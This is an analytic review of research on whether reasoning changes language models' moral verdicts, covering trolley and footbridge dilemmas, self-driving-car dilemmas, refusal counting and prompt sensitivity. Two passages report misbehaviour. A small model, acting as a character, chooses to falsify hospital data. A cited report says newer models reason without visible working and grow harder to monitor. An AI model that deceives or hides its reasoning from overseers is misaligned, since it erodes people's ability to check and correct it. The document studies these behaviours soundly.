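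The effort setting also does not guarantee a particular amount of reasoning. In a small follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 produced a reasoning trace for only 3 of its 24 responses at high effort, while Gemini 3.5 Flash produced one for most questions. If a model's judgments do not change at higher effort, the extra reasoning may have made no difference, or there may have been little extra reasoning. Future experiments could distinguish these explanations by counting each model's reasoning tokens.

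### Fast answers and reasoned answers

In *Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, Arthur Buzelin and colleagues compared fast and reasoned answers to moral dilemmas. The dilemmas covered taboos, trolley problems and conflicts between principles for AI. Models without reasoning agreed more closely with human intuitions. Those with reasoning tended towards consequentialist (outcome-based) or rule-based choices, and sometimes overrode people's autonomy or privacy.

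This result gives Greene's prediction little support, because "consequentialist or rule-based choices" include both utilitarian and deontological verdicts. It fits better with the idea that reasoning makes a model apply an explicit principle, whichever one it starts with.

Buzelin and colleagues also conclude that reasoning can move models away from human values. People who reflect on sacrificial dilemmas mostly keep their first verdict, so a model that departs from their intuitions probably departs from their considered judgments, and hence their values, too. The same may not be true of privacy or taboos, where people might well revise a first reaction.

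A prompt that asks for explicit reasoning changes the wording, the amount of computation and the subject the model writes about, all at once. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) held the amount of computation roughly constant. The models chose what to do in situations where breaking a moral norm would bring some benefit. In one, a hospital worker named Dana could falsify waiting times to win a bonus that would save three jobs, including Dana's. In separate calls, the models judged which option was right for the person in the story. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, judged that Dana should report the true waiting times. But when it had to act as Dana and reply with only a letter, it chose to falsify them in 20 of 32 attempts.

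The judgment came after written reasoning but the action did not, so part of this gap might be a difference between slow and fast answers. To test the effect of reasoning, Reblitz-Richardson had models either write about the stakes or complete a non-moral task of the same length before acting. Writing about the stakes led to fewer violations than the other task in both OLMo-3 and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. What the model wrote about therefore mattered, not just how much it wrote, much as thinking about reasons affected people differently from thinking about intuitions.

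Forbidding written reasoning may not remove deliberation either. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute describes the tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### Analogues of cognitive load

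Researchers have also begun to apply the term "cognitive load" to models. CogInterp's *Accepted Papers*, the programme of the workshop where Buzelin and colleagues presented, lists two posters with the term in their titles. In people, load takes up limited attention, and someone asked to remember digits forgets them if they stop rehearsing.

Adding a digit task to a model's prompt does not occupy its memory as it would a person's. The digits stay in the input, where the model can access them at every step without rehearsing them. If it has to give its verdict in one token, it doesn't have to do anything with the digits first. Irrelevant text can still change the answer, because everything in the input can influence the next token, but that is closer to giving a person a confusing story than to occupying their memory.

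Images are a more interesting possible substitute for time pressure. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that accept both text and pictures, presenting the same dilemmas in three ways. In text mode, the model read a short description. In image mode, it saw a scene in the style of a video game, with the dilemma written in the picture. In caption mode, it first described the scene and copied out the writing, then decided from its own text. Nine of the dilemmas varied the numbers of people, ranging from sacrificing ten people to save one, to sacrificing one to save ten.

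In text mode, LLaMA-3.2-90B acted in about 10% of cases when acting would sacrifice ten people to save one, and in about 60% when it would sacrifice one to save ten. In image mode, it acted in 30% to 35% of cases regardless of the numbers. Most of the other models also became less sensitive to the numbers with images. Caption mode gave results close to text mode, so the extra detail in the scenes did not cause the change. Yang and colleagues conclude that images activate "intuition-like pathways" that override more deliberate reasoning.

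Process dissociation can be used to compare the effect of image mode on LLaMA with the effect of cognitive load on people. In text mode, LLaMA refuses to sacrifice ten people to save one (the congruent case) 90% of the time, and refuses to sacrifice one to save ten (the incongruent case) 40% of the time. These rates give a utilitarian parameter *U* of 0.50 and a deontological parameter *D* of 0.80. In image mode, *U* falls to at most 0.05, while *D* is still about 0.7. This looks like the load effect that Conway and Gawronski reported, but much stronger.

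But a model that failed to use the numbers in the picture would produce the same pattern without any change in its moral reasoning. When Yang and colleagues tested whether the models could read the writing, the models copied it with more than 95% accuracy. However, the models also copied out the text in caption mode, where they remained sensitive to the numbers. In image mode they had to decide without writing it out first. The pictures may therefore have deprived the models of useful text instead of filling up a limited memory. Qwen3-VL-32B was also more consistent across the three modes than the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, as one would expect if the problem were weak image processing.

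The results for LLaVA-v1.6-34B resemble the effects of cognitive load on people even less. This model acted in about 10% of cases in text mode and in nearly all cases in image mode, including those where acting would sacrifice ten people to save one. Neither a stronger aversion to harm nor a greater concern for consequences would lead to that choice. In Trémolière and Bonnefon's results, by contrast, people under load became more responsive to the number of lives at stake.

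A model's limited resource is the number of tokens it may write. An experimenter could give a model 200 tokens for reasoning about the footbridge case and make it use 100 of them, at intervals, to write out an unrelated count. A second group of runs would have 100 tokens for the dilemma and no count. If the two groups gave the same verdicts, the count's only effect would have been to leave fewer tokens for the dilemma. If the verdicts differed, the interruptions themselves would matter, as Leibo and colleagues' account of cognitive load implies.

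## Does reasoning before answering change whom a model saves?

An experimenter can test what written reasoning does by asking a model to explain its verdict either beforehand, so that the explanation works as a chain of thought, or afterward, so that the verdict is a direct answer. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in dozens of models.

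### The dilemmas and the two measures

In each of their 640 dilemmas, a self-driving car with failed brakes is about to kill one of two groups, and the model has to choose which group to save. The groups differ in age, gender, social status or fitness. Each group has one to five people, and in half of the dilemmas the two groups are the same size. The dilemmas are based on the Moral Machine, a website where people made about 40 million choices of this kind.

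UTILITY measures the model's verdicts. In the published paper, it is the share of the 320 unequal dilemmas in which the model saves the larger group. In an earlier version, Samway and colleagues defined it as the share of the additional lives at stake that the model saves. Suppose a model saves one person instead of two in one dilemma, and five people instead of one in another. It scores 0.5 by the published definition. By the earlier one it scores 0.8, because there was one additional life at stake in the first dilemma and four in the second, and the model saved four of those five. The two versions of the paper report identical averages, so it is unclear which formula produced them. By either definition, a model that always saves the larger group scores 1, and one that chooses at random scores about 0.5.

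CDGAP is the share of a model's stated reasons that are consequentialist minus the share that are deontological. If a model gives ten reasons, six consequentialist and four deontological, its CDGAP is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Samway and colleagues read about 100 responses and identified 16 types of reason. They classed eight as consequentialist, such as saving the most lives or saving the people who will contribute most to society, and eight as deontological, such as treating everyone as equals, protecting the vulnerable or following the law.

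The published version also weights reasons by relevance, so the most relevant counts 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. An explanation that relies mainly on equality and secondly on the number of lives then scores (1/2 − 1) / (1 + 1/2) = −0.33, whereas the simple difference would be 0.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the explanations into these types. Two graduate students labelled a sample by hand, one labelling 64 responses and the other eight, and Gemini's labels matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.82. (F1 combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the right labels that it found, and 1 is perfect.) Using GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 mini instead of Gemini gave almost the same CDGAP scores. But the students labelled only reasoning that came before a verdict, so nobody checked how well Gemini labels explanations written afterwards, and the comparison between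 the two orders depends on labelling both accurately.

### Reasoning first or deciding first

| Dilemmas | UTILITY, verdict first | UTILITY, reasoning first | CDGAP, verdict first | CDGAP, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.641 | 0.792 | 0.230 | 0.052 |
| Age | 0.610 | 0.783 | 0.576 | 0.364 |
| Gender | 0.672 | 0.820 | −0.003 | −0.143 |
| Social status | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.103 | −0.042 |
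| Fitness | 0.648 | 0.795 | 0.243 | 0.028 |

Reasoning before answering raised UTILITY by about 15 points, with similar gains for all four kinds of dilemma. The pooled experiments suggest a shift of only three or four points for people, although they used sacrificial dilemmas rather than dilemmas about cars.

Samway and colleagues suggest that a model which decides first relies on associations from its training, such as one between doctors and social worth, and so saves one doctor over five criminals. Reasoning would then make it consider the numbers. Another possible explanation is that models sometimes favour an option because of its position, whatever it contains. The larger group comes first in some of the unequal dilemmas and second in others, so a model that always answered "A" would score about 0.5.

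Suppose that a model saves the larger group whenever its answer depends on the content of the dilemma, and otherwise answers "A". A UTILITY of 0.641 would then mean that the content affected its answer in 28% of the dilemmas, and 0.792 would mean 58%. Reasoning would have made the content matter more often without changing the model's values. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Among models that reasoned first, those that gave the same answer when the options were swapped also tended to have higher UTILITY, with a correlation of 0.64. But the link is partly automatic, since a model whose answer often changes with the order of the options cannot score highly.

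Other studies also suggest that reasoning helps models with the task itself. In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), all 12 models did better on moral datasets with set answers when they reasoned before choosing a label. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark of moral rules, found that models easily follow a rule such as avoiding direct personal harm, but are inconsistent at comparing the proportion of people each option would harm. Comparing one person with five takes hardly any arithmetic, though, so in the car dilemmas reasoning probably helps by making models consider the numbers at all.

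The two prompts also labelled the reasoning section differently. Samway and colleagues changed "Scratchpad" to "Reasoning" in the verdict-first prompt because most models, when asked for a "Decision" and then a "Scratchpad", wrote the scratchpad first anyway. The new label is unlikely to explain a gain of 15 points, because when the researchers reworded the dilemmas in three ways for nine of the models, UTILITY scores stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.90.

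The order of explanation and verdict also matters outside life-and-death cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. They gave 100 posts to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, compared with about 8.3% when the models judged posts again with the same prompt.

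The real effect of order in that study is probably smaller than the gap between these figures. The 100 posts included equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, so they contained a larger share of contested quarrels than the full set of 2,939 posts that gave the 8.3%. And when Van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the verdict first and only moved the instructions into the system prompt, 22.5% of verdicts changed. A high rate of change is therefore weak evidence that reasoning caused the changes. The car dilemmas are better evidence because the verdicts moved consistently towards the larger group. The Reddit verdicts moved only slightly in any one direction, with the share that blamed one side alone falling from 71.0% to 67.2% when the explanation came first.

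### More lives saved, with fewer appeals to consequences

When models reasoned before answering, their verdicts moved towards saving more people, but their stated reasons became more deontological. Ignoring the few reasons that fit neither class, the consequentialist share of the weighted reasons fell from about 62% (a CDGAP of 0.230) to about 53% (0.052). With reasoning first, the average was still slightly consequentialist, as were 26 of the 48 models that Samway and colleagues list by family. They therefore overstate the result when they conclude that chains of thought "tend to favor deontological principles".

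CDGAP fell even though a model that saves more people might be expected to talk more about consequences. One reason is that UTILITY uses only the 320 dilemmas with unequal groups, while CDGAP uses all 640. In every model, the reasons were more deontological when the groups were the same size. For example, when choosing between one man and one woman, a model wrote that it had no moral basis for preferring either and had to choose at random. Such an answer lowers CDGAP but doesn't affect UTILITY.

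How the reasons are classified matters even more. Samway and colleagues class "egalitarianism", the idea that all individuals are morally equal, as deontological. But if every life counts equally, five lives count for more than one, and models that often cited egalitarianism also tended to have high UTILITY. Several of the consequentialist reasons can favour the smaller group. A model choosing between one doctor and five criminals could save the doctor because of what doctors contribute to society. If it reasons first and decides that all six lives have equal value, it will save the five, which raises its UTILITY and lowers its CDGAP.

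Counting this change as a move away from consequentialism is odd, since utilitarians also give everyone's welfare equal weight. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that many of their reasons could belong to either theory. They also found no reliable correlation between a model's UTILITY and its CDGAP (*r* = −0.17). CDGAP best describes the vocabulary a model uses to defend its choices, and is a poor guide to how utilitarian those choices are.

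More recent models apply the same idea of equality to choices between equal numbers of people. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked 12 models who should receive the only available kidney: a patient with no history of harmful behaviour, or one whose drinking, smoking or drug use may have contributed to the illness. Most models preferred to decide at random, whereas 67.6% of people chose the first patient.

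Seven of the models could answer with thinking mode on or off. In five of them, reasoning raised their ratings of how responsible the second patient was for the harmful behaviour and its results. But if anything, it moved their choices further towards a random draw. Models that rated the patient highly responsible usually acknowledged this in their written reasoning, then set it aside on grounds of fairness. If reasoning makes models treat people as equals, it could lead them to save the larger group when the numbers differ and to choose a lottery when the numbers are equal.

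### Models trained to reason

Samway and colleagues also paired six reasoning-trained models with the most similar ordinary models. They told the ordinary models to reason before deciding, so both models in each pair wrote a chain of thought. The comparison is therefore between kinds of reasoning, and cannot show how a model's choices change when it reasons first instead of answering directly.

| Ordinary model | Reasoning counterpart | UTILITY | CDGAP |
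|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.58 → 0.87 | −0.08 → 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | R1 Distill Llama 70B | 0.74 → 0.99 | −0.12 → −0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | QwQ 32B | 0.77 → 0.93 | −0.09 → 0.18 |
| Qwen 3 30B A3B | same model, thinking mode on | 0.92 → 0.94 | −0.04 → 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.09 → 0.05 |
| Qwen 3 32B | same model, thinking mode on | 0.95 → 1.00 | −0.23 → −0.01 |

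UTILITY rose in all six pairs, by 0.02 to 0.29. The three ordinary models that started below 0.8 gained 0.23 on average, and the three that started above 0.9 gained 0.03. This is a ceiling effect, because a model that already saves the larger group 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points. Qwen 3 32B, for example, gained only 0.05 but reached the maximum. The small gains therefore do not show that reasoning matters less in stronger models.

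CDGAP rose in five of the six pairs, whereas it fell when ordinary models reasoned before deciding. So more reasoning does not always make a model's reasons more deontological. The evidence is weak, because there are only six pairs and both results are only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.043 for UTILITY and 0.041 for CDGAP).

Samway and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may make reasoning models better at trading off numbers. The pairs with the largest gains do not fit this explanation very well. DeepSeek made the two R1 versions of Llama by training them on text R1 had written, without reinforcement learning. They may have learned from R1's examples how to compare numbers, or they may have just learned R1's verdicts.

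*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared 75 model configurations on similar car dilemmas and also found that reasoning had larger effects in smaller models. Takemoto measured how far each model was from the average person on nine preferences, including saving more people, younger people and people who obey the law. Reasoning models were closer to the average person than ordinary models of the same size. According to the fitted equation, reasoning reduces the distance by about a fifth in a model with 8 billion parameters and about a tenth in one with 70 billion.

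But being closer to people overall is different from saving as many lives as possible, because people do not always choose the larger group. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) found that early models shared people's preference for saving more lives but tended to be more uncompromising in their decisions. A reasoning model with a UTILITY of 1.00 may now favor the larger group more strongly than people typically do, even if it has moved closer to them on other preferences.

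### The effect of preference training

A tendency to save the larger group could also come from preference training, which teaches a model to write answers like those that people or other models have rated highly. Samway and colleagues compared models before and after direct preference optimisation, a common form of this training that uses pairs of better and worse answers. All of these models reasoned before deciding.

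UTILITY rose in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 0.13, stayed level in three and fell by 0.02 in one. Twelve of the 16 comparisons started from the same model, Tülu 2 13B, and each used a different set of preferences. Their average gain was about 0.025, much less than the 0.15 from reasoning first. However, Tülu 2 13B started at 0.57, barely better than chance, so preference training might have had a different effect on a model that compared the groups more reliably.

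The effect of preference training on stated reasons depended on the model and the data, with changes in CDGAP from −0.15 to +0.24. In the earlier version of the paper, Samway and colleagues had concluded from only four comparisons that preference training generally makes the reasons of larger models more deontological. They dropped this conclusion from the published version, which added 12 comparisons, and in 11 of these the reasons became more consequentialist.

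### Which stated reasons go with the verdicts?

Samway and colleagues correlated how often each model gave a type of reason with the model's UTILITY. The correlations were generally much stronger for reasons that came before the decision. For instance, when models reasoned first, those that often cited the number of lives were the most likely to save the larger group. Samway and colleagues infer that a chain of thought reflects how a model decides more faithfully than an explanation it writes afterwards, but they do not claim to have shown that the reasons cause the verdicts.

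The inference is plausible, but these correlations compare models rather than individual answers. A model that often mentions the number of lives may save more people on average and still give a misleading account of a particular choice. In one dilemma, which required choosing between five men and five homeless people, a model wrote that it might be marginally better to save the group with higher social standing, then saved the homeless people. To find out whether the reasoning produced a verdict, an experimenter would have to change the reasoning and see whether the verdict changed.

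### From cars to the footbridge

A rise in UTILITY would support Greene's theory only if saving the larger group meant overriding an aversion to harming someone. The car dilemmas do not require this, because the car will kill one group or the other and neither group's death is a means of saving anyone. Someone who would never push a man off a bridge can consistently steer the car away from five people and towards one. Reasoning could therefore raise a model's UTILITY to 1 without making it more likely to endorse using one person as a means of saving others.

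This difference can strongly affect people's answers. Before Tamura and colleagues showed people any counterarguments, 64.6% approved of the sacrifice in the switch case but only 26.9% in the footbridge case. Models may treat the cases differently too. In *CORDA*, models readily followed a rule against direct personal harm. That rule applies to the push in the footbridge case but gives no reason to prefer either group in the car dilemmas.

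Models also had to choose in every car dilemma. If a model refused or used the wrong format, Samway and colleagues asked again, up to ten times. They report that many apparent refusals were only formatting errors, but a real refusal to choose between lives may reflect a moral objection, which this procedure discards.

None of the models in the study is more recent than spring 2025, and several already gave the utilitarian answer every time. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in the switch case with models from mid-2025. Every model, whether or not it was a reasoning model, pulled the lever to save five people when doing so would kill one, and also when it would kill four. Among visitors to the website that supplied the dilemmas, 73% pulled the lever in the first case and 68% in the second. Reasoning cannot make the models' verdicts in these cases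 any more utilitarian, so a test of Greene's prediction needs a case like the footbridge.

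## Are reasoning-trained models readier to sacrifice one person for five?

OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning-trained model, approved of pushing the man off the footbridge in 40% of its answers. GPT-4o, an ordinary model released four months earlier, never approved. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2025) reported both results.

They put the switch case and the footbridge case to each model 1,000 times, with default settings and a new request each time. They began the switch prompt with "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and asked for only a Yes or No and the number of deaths. Himmelreich later reused this prompt. The footbridge prompt had the same form but named the Footbridge Dilemma and used the question "Should I push the person off the bridge?" Neither prompt described the case, so the model had to recall it.

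| Share of answers | GPT-4o, switch | o1-mini, switch | GPT-4o, footbridge | o1-mini, footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 41.5% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 40.1% |
| No | 30.7% | 0.0% | 89.0% | 19.4% |
| No clear answer | 26.1% | 0.7% | 9.2% | 7.4% |
| Refusal | 1.7% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 33.1% |

Pfeffer and colleagues suggest that models with better logic may favour utilitarianism because it works like arithmetic, whereas respect for personal rights is harder to turn into a procedure. They also wonder whether the developers' moral views are responsible. Their data cannot show whether either explanation is right, because the two models may differ in many ways besides reasoning. They tested one prompt per dilemma and one company's models, and call for a much larger research programme.

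GPT-4o's divided answers to the switch case should have raised suspicion about the prompt. Pfeffer and colleagues describe them as similar to those of people in surveys, but 81% of the people in Awad and colleagues' large sample endorsed pulling the lever, compared with 57% of GPT-4o's clear answers. The switch case is the easy dilemma, and there was no obvious reason for an ordinary model's answers to be so divided on it.

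### Four models and four wordings

Since its release, ChatGPT's answers on whether to sacrifice one person to save five have depended on how the question is worded. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked it the question in several ways in December 2022, two weeks after the launch. It argued for the sacrifice in some conversations and against it in others.

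Himmelreich first repeated the 2025 experiment with the original prompts, sending each model 1,000 requests per dilemma. He tested two ordinary models, GPT-4o (the same version as before) and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and two reasoning-trained models, o3-mini and o3. OpenAI had retired o1-mini, and o3-mini is its closest successor.

Himmelreich then put each dilemma to the models in four wordings, 100 times each. The first was the original. The second asked for "No or Yes", in case a model favours whichever answer comes first. The third described the scenario in full, including who would die in each case, and still asked "Should I pull the lever?" The fourth kept the name of the dilemma but asked "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?", a question about the action rather than a request for advice.

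| Share endorsing the sacrifice | Original | "No or Yes" | Full description | "Morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| Switch, GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Switch, o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Switch, o3 | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
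| Footbridge, o3 | 5% | 6% | 43% | 9% |

In the switch case, GPT-4o endorses pulling the lever as readily as the reasoning-trained models do once the prompt describes the scenario or asks about permissibility.

Himmelreich also cites GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary model that endorsed pulling the lever every time on the original prompt. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because on the switch case the model seems to favour the word "Yes" whatever it means. When another version asked "Should I NOT pull the lever?" and allowed only "Yes, don't pull the lever" or "No, pull the lever", GPT-4o-mini chose the first in 91 of 100 attempts, contradicting its other answers. The two reasoning-trained models never made this mistake.

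Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's low score on the original prompt to safety refusals, which "Should I...?" triggers because it sounds like a request for advice. This can only be part of the explanation, because the full description also asks "Should I pull the lever?" and GPT-4o answered Yes every time without refusing. Naming the dilemma without describing it also seems to contribute, since some of GPT-4o's unclear answers asked which version of the scenario the user had in mind. The listed wording of the description and permissibility prompts also ends at "Yes or No", without asking for a death count, which may be another difference.

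GPT-4o also often answered No outright. When the prompt named the trolley problem and asked "Should you pull the lever?", it never refused, and 59% of its answers were No, 38% were Yes and 3% were unclear. Prompts that only name the dilemma therefore lead GPT-4o to give deontological verdicts, as well as to withhold utilitarian ones by refusing. The deontological verdicts disappear when the prompt spells the case out.

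The footbridge results are harder to interpret. GPT-4o never endorsed the push under any wording. The full description raised endorsement from 2% to 71% for o3-mini and from 5% to 43% for o3. But o3's rate was only 9% when the question was whether pushing is morally permissible, which is odd because an action that someone should take must also be permissible. The difference may be due to the description rather than the word "permissible", but it is impossible to tell from these data because no footbridge prompt combined the full description with that word.

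GPT-4o-mini shows the opposite pattern. It never endorsed the push when the prompt described it and asked "Should I?", but it called the push permissible 92% of the time. These answers are consistent, since an action can be permissible without being what one ought to do, but the model's answers to the negated question give reason to doubt that it is drawing this distinction.

If several wordings measure the same underlying disposition, they should give similar results. By this test, GPT-4o has a stable response to the footbridge case and o3-mini does not. A statement such as "o3-mini is 71% utilitarian" is therefore true of only one prompt, and comparing models is informative only when both are given the same wording.

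### When a refusal looks like a verdict

A refusal lowers the share of Yes answers just as a No does, so that share alone is not enough to distinguish a model that declines to discuss violence from one that objects to using a person as a means.

The footbridge answers from o1-mini show how much this can matter. Of 1,000 requests, 401 produced a Yes, 194 a No, 74 no clear answer and 331 a refusal. The utilitarian rate depends on which of these go into the denominator:

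All answers: 401 / 1,000 = 40.1%

Refusals excluded: 401 / 669 = 59.9%

Only Yes and No: 401 / 595 = 67.4%

The model o1-mini usually endorses the push under the second and third calculations, but not under the first. Pfeffer and colleagues report the first figure in their table but exclude refusals from their graph.

Leaving out refusals is reasonable if they have nothing to do with the dilemma, and some clearly do not. Pfeffer and colleagues think most of o1-mini's refusals come from restrictions on violent content. Himmelreich went through their data and found that 28 of the footbridge answers, but none of the switch answers, treated the question as a real crisis and directed the user to mental health services.

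But excluding refusals also assumes that the missing answers would have split in the same way as the others, which o3-mini's answers make doubtful. On the original footbridge prompt it gave 2 Yeses, 12 Nos and 86 refusals, so the Yes rate without refusals is 14%. Asking for "No or Yes" cut the refusals by 34, to 52, and the Nos rose by the same number. Describing the scenario cut the refusals to zero and produced 71 Yeses and 29 Nos. The first rewording suggests that refusals were replacing Nos, and the second that they were mostly replacing Yeses, unless the description also changed the model's verdict.

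A more cautious method is to calculate the lowest possible rate of Yes answers by counting every refusal and unclear answer as a No, and the highest by counting them all as Yes. In the 2025 footbridge data, the range is 40.1% to 80.6% for o1-mini and 0% to 11.0% for GPT-4o. In the switch case, it is 99.2% to 100% for o1-mini and 41.5% to 69.3% for GPT-4o. The two models' ranges don't overlap in either case, so the differences that Pfeffer and colleagues found remain however refusals and unclear answers are counted. Only the change of wording removes the difference in the switch case.

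For o3-mini on the original footbridge prompt, the larger sample of 1,000 gives a range of 3.4% to 91.9%, which is too wide to tell us much.

The utilitarian rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. Many of GPT-4o's answers to the switch case begin with an apology for not giving a simple answer and then discuss the dilemma at length. Like the 2025 study, Himmelreich classes these as unclear answers, which leaves 137 refusals in 1,000 answers. A stricter rule, which counts any answer with refusal language as a refusal, gives 436. There are 303 Yes answers under both rules, but when refusals are excluded, the utilitarian rate is 35% under the first rule and 54% under the second.

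Some researchers argue that refusing is itself a moral choice. *CORDA* scores a refusal as if the model had chosen to do nothing, because inaction also has foreseeable consequences. This hardly affects the results for nine of its ten models, which each refused less than 2.6% of prompts. The tenth, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused 19% overall and 29% in the medical scenarios. One medical scenario is about whether a surgeon should kill a healthy patient for organs that would save five others. A model that refuses to discuss it gets the same score as one that objects to the killing.

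Calling inaction a choice makes more sense for a person standing at the lever than for a chatbot whose filter has reacted to the words "push the person off the bridge". Pfeffer and colleagues argue more convincingly that the unclear answers may reflect an awareness that the question is difficult. Himmelreich replies that GPT-4o's failures to answer are not evidence of a moral stance, partly because their frequency changed sharply within days.

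### The same prompt nine days later

On 5 March 2026, GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever in 30.3% of 1,000 answers to the original switch prompt. On 14 March, with the same prompt, settings and model version, it did so in 14 of 100. If the true rate had still been 30%, a result that low would have come up by chance less than once in a thousand times. During the first session, the rate had stayed between 30.0% and 30.4% in each quarter of the data.

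Refusals and unclear answers together rose from 49% on 5 March to 69% on 14 March. If the clear answers on 14 March had split between Yes and No as they did on 5 March, 18% of all answers would have been Yes. Most of the fall in Yes answers therefore comes from GPT-4o giving fewer verdicts. The rest could be chance, because only 31 of the 100 answers on 14 March were clear.

Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or other software around the model. OpenAI's responses include a code, the system fingerprint, that identifies the configuration behind each answer. It might have confirmed this, but Himmelreich did not record it. The 2025 study had found a rate of 41.5% with the same version and prompt, so the same weights have now produced three quite different results.

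A drop of 16 points is several times the average effect of deliberation on people. A researcher who tested an ordinary model one week and a reasoning-trained model the next could mistake the effect of a new filter for an effect of reasoning. The comparison of wordings avoids this problem because Himmelreich collected all the data for it on 14 March.

### Which part of the claim survives

Reasoning-trained models are not readier to sacrifice one person for five in the switch case. When the case is fully described, GPT-4o endorses pulling the lever as often as o3-mini and slightly more often than o3, which sometimes refuses. Himmelreich concludes that reasoning instead makes answers to this case less sensitive to wording. This fits the results on three "Should I...?" prompts, where GPT-4o's endorsement rate ranged from 14% to 100% and o3's only from 86% to 94%.

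In the footbridge case, the answer is partly yes. o3-mini and o3 endorsed the push more often than GPT-4o in every wording. The margin was only a few percentage points on the two prompts that named the dilemma and asked for advice, but 43 and 71 points with the full description. Samples of 100 have a margin of error of up to ten points either way, so the 43- and 71-point gaps are far too large to be chance.

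Reasoning-trained models are generally more utilitarian than GPT-4o, but more utilitarian than GPT-4o-mini only on some prompts. On the original footbridge prompt, with 1,000 requests per model, GPT-4o-mini endorsed the push in 7.7% of answers, o3 in 10.2% and o3-mini in 3.4%. When only Yes and No answers are counted, o3-mini rises to 30% and o3 to 22%, while GPT-4o-mini stays at 7.7%. On the permissibility question, GPT-4o-mini gave the utilitarian answer far more often than either o3 or o3-mini.

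The remaining result resembles the prediction of Greene's theory, with a gap in the footbridge case and none in the switch case. But the gap is more than ten times the human effect, and GPT-4o may be the reason. About half of the people in Awad and colleagues' sample approved of the push. GPT-4o, which rejects it 97 to 100 times out of 100, is more rigid than any ordinary group of people, while o3 and o3-mini, at 43% and 71%, are closer to the human average. Safety training may have made GPT-4o unusually absolute about physical violence, and o3's later training may have happened to relax this. Comparing different models cannot distinguish that possibility from an effect of reasoning, and most of the paired comparisons on self-driving-car dilemmas have the same weakness. Kahane's objection also applies, since a Yes need not reflect any concern for the greater good.

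### Other developers and newer models

For models not made by OpenAI, most of the evidence is verdicts, without a comparison between reasoning-trained models and others. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) tested eight chatbots on both dilemmas. Seven endorsed pulling the lever and one declined to choose. Six rejected the push, one declined to choose, and Google's Gemini endorsed it.

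Ding and colleagues compared reasoning and ordinary models from six developers. They limited refusals by telling the models to answer "without evasion" and switching off safety filters where they could. The reasoning versions of Qwen and Gemini pulled the lever about seven percentage points more often than the ordinary versions, or in roughly two more of the 27 dilemmas. Some of the 27 have little to do with sacrificing one person for several, such as a choice between a cat and five lobsters, and the set does not include the footbridge case.

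*CORDA*, from August 2026, covers ten small and medium-sized models from seven developers. All ten pulled the lever in more than 90% of runs. Nine declined to push the man in more than half of their runs, even when the prompt told them to put minimising harm to humans above everything else. They were even less likely to throw someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat or take organs from a healthy patient. *CORDA* interprets this as a habit from safety training that persists even when the instructions rank the priorities differently. It does not compare reasoning-trained models with ordinary ones, and it warns that larger models may behave differently.

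In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested five larger reasoning-trained models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. With thinking mode off, or at its minimum for Gemini, all five judged it permissible to pull the lever, but only Gemini judged it permissible to push the stranger. Reasoning training has evidently not led most of these models to accept the push when they answer at once.

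The models split more evenly on the loop case, where the one person's body stops the trolley but nobody pushes anyone. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen accepted the sacrifice, while Claude and GPT-5.5 rejected it. These models had the same general kind of training, so their disagreement suggests that developers' other choices matter a good deal. A Gemini model was also the exception in the footbridge case in 2025, but two cases are weak evidence of a pattern.

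Madur asked each question only three times per setting, but the verdicts were fairly stable. On a separate set of ten scenarios, each in two wordings, every model gave the same verdict to both versions at least nine times out of ten. This is much more consistent than o3-mini was on the footbridge, but the test was also milder. Each pair was meant to ask the same thing in different words, whereas the footbridge wordings, "Should I push?" and "Is it permissible to push?", are different questions.

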